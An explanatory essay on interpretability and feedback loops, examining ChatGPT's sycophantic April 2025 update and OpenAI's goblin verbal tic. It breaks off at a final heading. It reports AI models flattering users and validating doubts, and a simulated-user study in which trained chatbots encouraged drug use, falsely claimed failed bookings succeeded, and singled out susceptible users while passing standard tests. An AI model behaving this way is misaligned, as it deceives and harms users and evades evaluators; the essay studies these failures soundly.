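# Why inspecting model weights cannot fully explain harms that emerge in deployment

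## Weights, deployed systems and feedback loops

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and they do not change until the developer trains the model again. People rarely use the weights alone. They use a deployed system, which combines the model with its instructions, its memory, the software around it, the other users, and the company that keeps updating it. Some harms appear only once people are using this larger system. For example, a chatbot may learn flattery from its users' ratings, a feed may change whom people follow, or a prompt that brings out odd behaviour may spread through a community. Interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside models, offers one way to look for the cause, but whether the cause can be found inside the model depends on how the harm came about.

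### Weights and activations

A chatbot runs on a language model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute an adjustment to each list and adds it to that list. It computes the adjustments partly by moving information from one token to another and partly by transforming the information already at each token. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs.

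The temporary numbers inside the model during such a round are its activations. The model can be written as a function f(x; θ), where θ is the weights and x is everything the model reads. All users of a given version share the same θ, but x differs between conversations, and the activations depend on both. A chatbot can therefore start behaving differently either because someone changed θ or because x changed.

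### How a chatbot gets its weights

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the remaining steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, the company scores the responses, and an algorithm updates the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

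Such a score is a reward signal, and a company combines many of them. OpenAI lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Some scores can come from a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the model's final behaviour, which nobody writes down in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

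Training continues after release. In the year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, the company tested many small training changes separately, then merged them into a single candidate. The candidate went through automated tests and hands-on trials by staff, followed by an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The name "GPT-4o" therefore covered a series of different weights. As Barez and colleagues point out, an evaluation from before an update describes a snapshot that is no longer running.

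### What surrounds the weights

Before a chatbot answers, software assembles its input, x. The input usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far. It may also include notes that a memory feature saved from earlier chats and text that a search tool has just retrieved. On a social media platform, the retrieved text may consist of other users' posts. Any of these can change the answer without changing the weights.

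Barez and colleagues report that plain prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that modify its activations, although prompting can become less effective in long conversations. They also note that a model may still use a search tool to find dangerous knowledge that its developers kept out of the training data.

Feeds add another component, the recommender system, which selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user. It typically contains a trained model that predicts what people will do and a rule for using those predictions. The rule can matter as much as the model. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two navigation services with identical traffic models that suggest different routes because one aims for early arrival and the other for low fuel use. Similarly, a feed that promotes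 posts likely to collect "likes" has very different effects from one that promotes posts likely to draw long comments. An engineer can change such a rule in ordinary code without changing the predictive model.

The company's update process surrounds all of this. It consists of the people and procedures that decide which data to collect, which signals to reward and which candidate to release. When a GPT-4o update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which changed x for everyone, and then brought back the previous model, which changed θ.

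### Ways of looking inside

Internal inspection is any study of a model's weights or activations meant to explain its behaviour. Much of it starts with a search for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for a concept such as refusal or the colour blue. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a feature: its strength has to predict that the concept is present, and changing it has to change the behaviour connected with the concept. The simplest candidates are single neurons, the units whose outputs make up part of the activations, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known one in an image model fired both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of patterns. Whether they need to is now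 in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples and that most neurons in current models can be understood as they are.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a model's activations. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. A flexible enough probe can even do well by exploiting noise. One common check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how far its accuracy falls.

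In circuit tracing, researchers try to follow how a model's components or features feed into one another to produce an output. This can give the most detailed explanation of any method, but mostly of very small events. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain the choice of one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise this way. This makes circuit tracing less useful when the behaviour in question is a conversation lasting weeks.

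If a problem appears right after an update, it is natural to compare the old model with the new one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) matches each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model and uses the differences to find behaviours that the fine-tuning introduced. Comparisons that rely on learned dictionaries of features carry a known risk of false alarms, because fine-tuning can rotate the pattern that represents a concept and make an old feature look new.

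None of these comparisons proves that a pattern causes anything, so researchers test for causation by intervening. In steering, they add a chosen vector v (a list of numbers) to the activations h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A simple way to get v is to average the activations over examples of the behaviour they want and subtract the average over examples of the behaviour they don't want. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical medical chatbot that advises a user who passed out that morning to go to hospital, then gives in when the user protests that it was probably just stress. A vector built from contrasting examples of standing firm and giving in would push the model to keep to its original advice. If steering changes the behaviour, the pattern has some causal influence on it, but this doesn't show how the behaviour normally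 arises. Vectors built from one set of examples also often work less well on related tasks.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that translates activations into sentences. The researchers train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more the description must have captured. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would complete the rhyme. Steering the model towards "mouse" instead worked about half the time. The descriptions contain made-up details, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and check the results with other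 methods.

Some of this work needs only the stored weights. An auditor can compare the weights of two versions before the public has used either. Reading activations always requires an input, and during live use the input is the real conversation, including the system prompt, memory notes and retrieved posts. Live reading therefore captures much of the deployed system that the weights don't contain. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, calls this white-box monitoring in *Interpretability team priorities update*, as opposed to black-box monitoring, which relies on a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey considers white-box monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But activations reflect only what reached the model, so they won't show why the ranking software selected a certain post or what the user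 did after closing the app.

### Three feedback loops

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change people or data, which then change the system's later inputs or training. Loops are not inherently harmful. A thermostat depends on one, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a system may have better properties with a loop than without it. For tracing a harm, it is useful to distinguish loops by what carries the change from one cycle to the next. Gilbert and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between control, behaviour and exogenous feedback.

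The conversation loop runs through the text of the chat. Each of the chatbot's answers becomes part of the input to its next answer, along with the user's reply. In the case of the patient who passed out, once the chatbot has agreed that it was only stress, that agreement stays in the transcript, the user feels confirmed, and the next exchange starts from there. The weights θ have not changed. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) expresses the cycle as O(t+1) = f(O(t), α·I(t)), where the next output depends on the previous output O(t) and the user's input I(t), and α sets how strongly that input counts. Reinforcing feedback amplifies the direction the exchange has taken, while corrective feedback pulls it back towards the original aim. Opening a new chat normally breaks the loop, unless a memory feature carries something over.

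The training-data loop changes θ itself. A music service recommends songs, people play some of them, and the company trains the next version on what people played. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) states that retraining creates a loop only if the system's decisions affect which data become available for it. A bank that retrains its lending model on repayment records has records only for the applicants it approved, so the next model gets no data on how rejected applicants would have done. If the bank received the same records regardless of its decisions, retraining would not create a loop. Thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot meet the condition, since people can rate only the answers they were shown. The loop can also span companies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes how model outputs end up in public data, later models train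 on that data, and errors may compound from one generation to the next.

In the surroundings loop, the change happens outside the model, in follow lists, in what authors decide to write, and in prompts that people copy from one another. For example, a navigation app finds a shortcut through a suburb, drivers take it, and the shortcut jams, as Gilbert and colleagues report from Los Gatos in California. The app then has to route people around traffic that it helped to create. Similarly, a social media recommendation can lead people to follow a new account, whose posts then become candidates for their later feeds. Gilbert and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, whose parameters may be technically static while their effects on society keep developing in ways nobody can specify in advance.

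Real products combine these loops. The seconds someone spends on a video can change that person's recommendations the same evening and also enter the data for the next round of training. This complicates repairs, because restoring an older set of weights removes what the training-data loop put into the model but doesn't change which accounts people followed in the meantime.

### Three questions about any case

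For a harm that emerged in deployment, three questions help to separate what internal inspection can contribute from what has to come from elsewhere.

Investigators can ask what they could have learned from the model's internals, whether or not anyone looked. The answer may differ for stored weights and live activations, and it may be only partial. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, its activations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker. This clue led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to malformed examples in the training data.

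Attributing a harm to a cause means establishing which factor, if changed, would have changed the outcome, and by how much. A randomised A/B test can do that fairly directly. Training records, logs of software changes and saved conversations can narrow down the possible causes. A company's own account of its mistake is often the only evidence outsiders get, but it deserves less confidence than an experiment that others can check.

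Investigators can also check what happened when someone undid the change. If the harm stops soon after an operator restores an old system prompt, the prompt very probably mattered, provided that nothing else changed on the same day. A harm that continues is harder to interpret. The investigators may have blamed the wrong factor, or they may have been right about what started the harm, but by then the follow lists, habits or copied prompts were enough to keep it going.

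## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI traced the change partly to training on users' ratings, which makes this a case of the training-data loop.

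### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. One user asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

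OpenAI watched usage data and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt as the quickest fix available, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous model. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. In a Tuesday afternoon post quoted by Fortune, Altman said that all free users were back on the old version and paying users were still waiting.

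OpenAI says that the new system prompt mitigated much of the problem, but that doesn't show the old prompt was at fault, because instructions can suppress a tendency that training has put into the weights. The rollback is better evidence that the fault lay in the update, but the update combined several changes, and restoring the old weights removed them all at once. To find out which change mattered, OpenAI would have had to train several versions, each with one change left out, and compare them. OpenAI's published accounts don't describe such a test.

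The rollback undid only the latest step towards flattery, because the restored version was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI internally called the withdrawn update "HH" and its predecessor from late March "GG". Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those included GG. OpenAI returned to GG anyway, because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

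### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first said, in a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its longer account, published on 2 May, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight any signal had.

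OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment", said that each change "may have played a part", and said the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Later research makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta tested 14 models on questions that invite undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long but impersonal text lowered it slightly, so the extra length was not the cause. This shows that a memory feature can increase inappropriate agreement through x alone, with θ fixed, but it doesn't settle how much memory contributed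 in April 2025.

Journalists' sources were less tentative about the ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI met in a "war room" on the Monday, reviewed what had gone into HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, also attribute the sycophancy to a shift towards user feedback, but say the practice began before the April update. ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results, a process it called "local user preference optimization" internally. Schechner and colleagues add that engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.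 If so, user feedback may also help explain why GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal.

### How a modest weight can change the outcome

An invented example shows how a new signal can override an old one that still works. Suppose that a user asks about a weak business plan and that training compares two possible answers. The candid answer scores 0.70 on the primary reward and 0.50 on user ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.90. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the combined score of an answer is

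R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × rating score.

The candid answer scores 0.70 − 0.20w and the flattering one scores 0.60 + 0.30w. These are equal at w = 0.20, so the flattering answer scores higher once ratings carry more than 20% of the weight.

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

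The example can also illustrate OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own. If the ratings get only 15% of the weight, the candid answer still wins, by 0.67 to 0.645. Another change, such as a new batch of data, might raise the flattering answer's primary score from 0.60 to 0.65. Without the ratings, the candid answer would still win, by 0.70 to 0.65. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by about 0.69 to 0.67, so an engineer who tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

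A small lead in score can produce a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βR), where R is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the two answers in the example start equally likely and β is 50, the model gives the flattering answer about 8% of the time when ratings carry 10% of the weight, and about 92% of the time when they carry 30%.

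Real reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

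Meta has run something close to the invented example on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart reaction from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on this prediction and the same weights on helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the high one, from a base of about one message in a thousand. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became more cheerful, and the high-weight version began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

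This is much firmer evidence of cause than OpenAI's account, because Meta assigned users to the versions at random and the weight was the only intended difference between them. But the side effect was different and fairly harmless. Another team with a chatbot in production also decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the team's paper, notes that users tend to click the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and compares the result to ChatGPT's problem. The team used the prediction only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

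### Research on whether people reward flattery

Researchers had suspected for years that human ratings contributed to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trace this hypothesis to Cotra in 2021 and Perez and colleagues in 2022, and test it more broadly. All five assistants they examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

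Sharma and colleagues found that human ratings could contribute to sycophancy, but not uniformly. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated with a statistical model how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

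Newer data also show a weak and uneven effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at three collections of human comparisons and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values. Much of it came from cases in which the user was right. But on plainly invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the third collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect depends heavily on who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as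 ChatGPT's users do, because people who share a misconception will tend to reward answers that repeat it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to blaming ratings for sycophancy. It studied three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released the weights after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, each model had reached at least 92% of its later score before preference training began. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

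This weakens the general claim that sycophancy comes from ratings. It matters less for the April update, where the question is why HH was more sycophantic than GG. Both versions came after pre-training and earlier fine-tuning, and the preference stages that Yang and colleagues studied did not use live ratings from a chatbot's own users. Their result is consistent with GPT-4o already tending to flatter users and the April changes strengthening that tendency.

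### Why the checks did not stop it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, already included a rule against flattering users. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

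The A/B test was misleading because its results favoured the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among the candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI had used similar feedback in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would be expected to do well. More participants would have made the result more precise, but the test would still have measured the wrong thing.

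In the hands-on trials before launch, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

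The testers' impressions conflicted with the trial results, and OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and to offer some updates first to volunteers for feedback.

OpenAI still had a commercial reason to train on user feedback. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that doing so had produced a "wow" bump in the number of daily users. In December 2025, Altman responded to competition from Google by telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the same report, he believed that the company had by then dealt with the worst effects of the approach.

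### Experiments with simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a controlled study of how training on user feedback can change a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process with each new version. The simulation let them control what kind of feedback the users gave, which nobody can do with the public.

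They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users reacted badly when told about the error. The other two covered political questions and advice on whether to try something risky. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. For example, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Training also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights.

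Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to identify those users from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice. It did this even when the details did not describe those users as gullible.

Standard tests missed most of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues or on a test for toxic language, and in the 2% experiment the differences disappeared. To prevent the behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot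 learned instead to talk users out of making the booking.

The study shows that feedback of this kind is enough to produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how often real users give such feedback, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup, especially the risky-advice setting, were unrealistic. They did no experiments on real users, citing cost and ethics. The heart-reaction trial by Han and colleagues is the closest later equivalent involving the public, and it found needless goodbyes in the model's replies. It reported averages broken down only by type of conversation, so it was poorly suited to finding behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

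ChatGPT's flattery was so widespread that people were mocking it within a day. If the same training had produced a model that flattered only its most susceptible users, far fewer people would probably have complained, and the A/B test averages would have looked just as good.

### What comparing the two versions could have shown

OpenAI had the weights of both HH and GG before the launch. Its researchers could have looked for an activation pattern that represents flattery, confirmed by steering that it influenced the model's responses, and compared its strength in the two versions on the same prompts. Yang and colleagues found such patterns in all three of their models, so the method might well have revealed that HH had a stronger tendency to flatter. But GG was also sycophantic, so the comparison would have understated how far GPT-4o had drifted overall.

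OpenAI could probably have learned as much without access to activations, by asking both versions for their opinion of a few hundred bad business plans and counting the compliments. Whatever the method, the result would have been one more warning, alongside the testers' unease, to weigh against a favourable A/B test.

The finished weights could not have revealed where the tendency came from, because thumbs-up ratings, fresher data and a change in some other reward can all push a model in the same direction. Yang and colleagues got further by measuring how strongly each set of training data activated the sycophancy pattern, but they needed the data and the weights from every stage, and they caution that a strong activation does not prove that a dataset caused the behaviour. Han and colleagues note that when a model is trained on user feedback, the users decide what gets rewarded, so researchers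 cannot easily say in advance what change to look for.

The weights also don't contain the reasons for the release. Those are in the A/B results, the testers' messages and the discussions before the decision, including any evidence of how plainly the Model Behavior team raised sycophancy. Outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's account and on employees who spoke to reporters. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

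## How OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin habit

A year after the flattering update, OpenAI published a much more detailed account of a harmless quirk. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities and gave figures for several of the steps.

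### From complaints to a personality setting

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase roughly coincided with the new model's release, although OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier. The overall level did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter for a few months.

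Mentions of "goblin" jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which personality setting each answer used. One setting users could choose, Nerdy, had a system prompt that told the model to be a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

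- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

OpenAI argues that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but these figures can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. A request for playful language might lead any model to use creature metaphors, and people who chose Nerdy may have asked about different things than other users did. OpenAI says the prompt only partly explained the quirk, and a third of the mentions came from answers written without it.

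### The reward for sounding nerdy

Because goblin mentions had grown from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers a model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

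Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that creatures merely appeared more often in tasks that earned high scores anyway. The audit is therefore good evidence that training pushed the model towards answers with creature words. It doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score, since an answer that mentions a goblin may also be livelier in other ways. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. The uncertainty matters little for explaining the habit, because training also reinforces incidental words in high-scoring answers. It is more important for the repair, because if the signal rewarded playfulness in general, the model could still pick up another verbal tic after goblins were filtered out.

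The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was or how much of the habit it caused. The reward also doesn't explain why the model first mentioned goblins, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already writes occasionally.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which did not explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 2% of answers to 6%, mentions without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

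The Nerdy prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since mentions also grew where the prompt was absent. But something else in the same training run, such as another reward, could have raised the rates both with and without the prompt. As with the April 2025 update, OpenAI has not published a retraining run that leaves out the suspected cause, which here is the Nerdy reward.

Transfer of this kind is common, which makes OpenAI's conclusion easier to believe. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often the models did the same on other topics. The two rates roughly followed the equation

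Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where p is the share of answers that show the trait and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a position on the standard bell curve. The constants α and β depended on the pair of topics, but for each pair a single line fitted all five models fairly well. For sycophancy the two rates were about equal, so a model that had learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them almost as often about money. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the topic and not the system prompt, so their lines give no estimate of how far the goblins should have travelled.

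OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which the model's own answers became training data:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to mention goblins.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so goblins turn up more often in the model's rollouts, the answers it generates during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
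5. The model learns from these examples and mentions goblins more readily still.

This training-data loop can run without any users. The fourth step allows the habit to continue after the setting that caused it is gone. Before that step, mentioning goblins raises the score only under the Nerdy prompt. Once goblins are in the fine-tuning examples, they are part of the text the model learns to imitate, and switching off the reward doesn't remove them.

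When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", so the model could have learned the habit from this data. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It doesn't say how many of these examples came from earlier models' rollouts, or estimate how much of the habit came through reused answers and how much through direct transfer from the reward.

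A fairly small share of such data can be enough to create the habit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to talk about goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in its fine-tuning data to bring in goblins, and in the preference data they made the answer with goblins the preferred one for another 5% of prompts. The model then discussed goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. These training examples were written to teach the habit, so GPT-5.5 would presumably have learned less from the same number of accidental ones.

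### Retiring Nerdy

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin and gremlin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Based on the traffic figures, total mentions of "goblin" would have dropped to about 34% of their previous level if former Nerdy users had then seen the word at the same rate as everyone else. Retiring the personality removed only its prompt, and GPT-5.4's weights still contained whatever the model had learned from the reward.

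GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

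The public found the instruction before OpenAI explained it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had posted on GitHub earlier the same week. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written after the discovery but before OpenAI's explanation, collected people's guesses about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had amplified their preference. Others blamed heavy training on code. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no instruction against words like "goblin" and confirmed from its own traffic that GPT models were using them.

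The post's author then tried to get GPT models to mention goblins and mostly failed. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all 20 times. One hundred answers from five GPT models to an open question about fantasy and adventure contained two mentions of goblins. The author took this as evidence that training on human feedback wasn't the cause, but conceded after OpenAI's explanation that Alexander seemed to have been right. Alexander was at least close, although OpenAI describes a reward signal and doesn't mention raters. Questions with one-word answers were a poor test of a habit that showed up in metaphors, and the author didn't have the ChatGPT traffic or reward scores that could have suggested a better test.

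As a longer-term fix, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Its account doesn't include results for a model trained after both changes. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the anti-goblin instruction, for users who want it to mention the creatures.

### What internal inspection might have added

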